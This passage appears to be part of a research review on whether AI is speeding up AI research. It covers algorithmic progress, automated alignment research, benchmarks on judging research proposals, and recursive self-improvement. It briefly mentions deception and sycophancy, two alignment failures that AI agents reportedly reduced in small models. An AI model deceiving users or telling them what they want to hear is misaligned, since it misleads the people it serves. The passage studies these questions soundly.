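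METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the field closest to AI research. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year from better software since 2013, with no recent change of pace. Developers have credited a language model in only one accepted change, which made the program 0.6% faster. AI set the latest recognised record in a contest to train an image-recognition network quickly, beating the previous record by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before.

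METR calls this a puzzle, since researchers have reported that even cheap AI systems can improve many algorithms. It suggests that people may have spent far more money on finding vulnerabilities, that models may be better at some kinds of discovery than others, or that the data may be worse in some fields. AI companies may also keep their best algorithms secret. Anthropic limits how much its public models help with developing frontier AI, so outsiders may have weaker research tools than its own staff. The public record is therefore evidence against a dramatic acceleration in algorithms generally, but not against one inside the leading companies.

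### Finding methods and judging proposals

Experiments suggest that AI can already do some parts of AI safety research. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

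This goes beyond what METR's agents achieved in the NanoGPT speedrun, where people given the same money would have done better. But the researchers had already defined the ten failures and could measure them, so the agents could try many methods and keep whatever worked, without having to decide which problems were worth solving.

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), tests something closer to that decision. Models had to pick the better of two safety research proposals, for 92 pairs that experts had judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

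With only 92 pairs, small differences in score mean little. A model that guessed at random would get 60% or more about 4% of the time, and the best of several such models would do so more often. The newer models' lower scores are weak evidence that judgement has become worse, but they show no sign that it has improved with the models' other abilities. The human figure also shows that people often disagree about which research is promising.

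AI does better when the question has a measurable answer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks, in some cases better than human experts. Judging whether a project is worthwhile is a different skill, and a company that has automated only score prediction still needs people to choose its research directions.

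### More compute, better ideas or AI assistance

Researchers cannot tell from public data how much compute, human ideas and AI assistance have each contributed to progress, because all three have grown together. More compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. AI assistance makes researchers more productive, and its effects appear in the same statistics as the effects of their own ideas. If a company doubles its pace of progress, the cause may be any combination of the three.

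Past steady growth fits several explanations equally well. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, all algorithmic progress comes from compute for experiments, while in others, it comes from researchers. Either kind of model can reproduce the trend as long as compute and research staff both grow exponentially. But they make very different predictions for a company with a million AI researchers and no additional chips.

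Whether AI progress is accelerating doesn't settle whether AI research has passed the threshold for a chain reaction of self-improvement. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), research can pass the threshold before anyone notices faster progress. Progress can also be fast below the threshold, for example because human researchers are unusually productive.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR and seven other economists, therefore uses a stricter test. It defines self-sustaining acceleration as AI speeding up its own progress without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. No leading company has held those inputs fixed, so none has publicly met or failed the test.

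In a July 2026 note on the paper, METR (2026) says the most uncertain link is how much a gain in AI ability speeds up algorithmic progress. An acceleration could fade if data, compute or experiments run short, or if AI improves only at narrow research skills. METR doesn't find the evidence for any of these possibilities overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing more data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that they track the number of researchers, how those researchers spend their time, how much compute goes to each kind of work, and what share of research spending goes to compute rather than salaries. A slowdown in compute growth would also provide evidence. If algorithms kept improving at the old rate while compute and staff grew more slowly, AI assistance would be the most likely reason. If algorithmic progress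 slowed in proportion to compute, however many AI systems the companies had doing research, that would suggest experiments had been the bottleneck.
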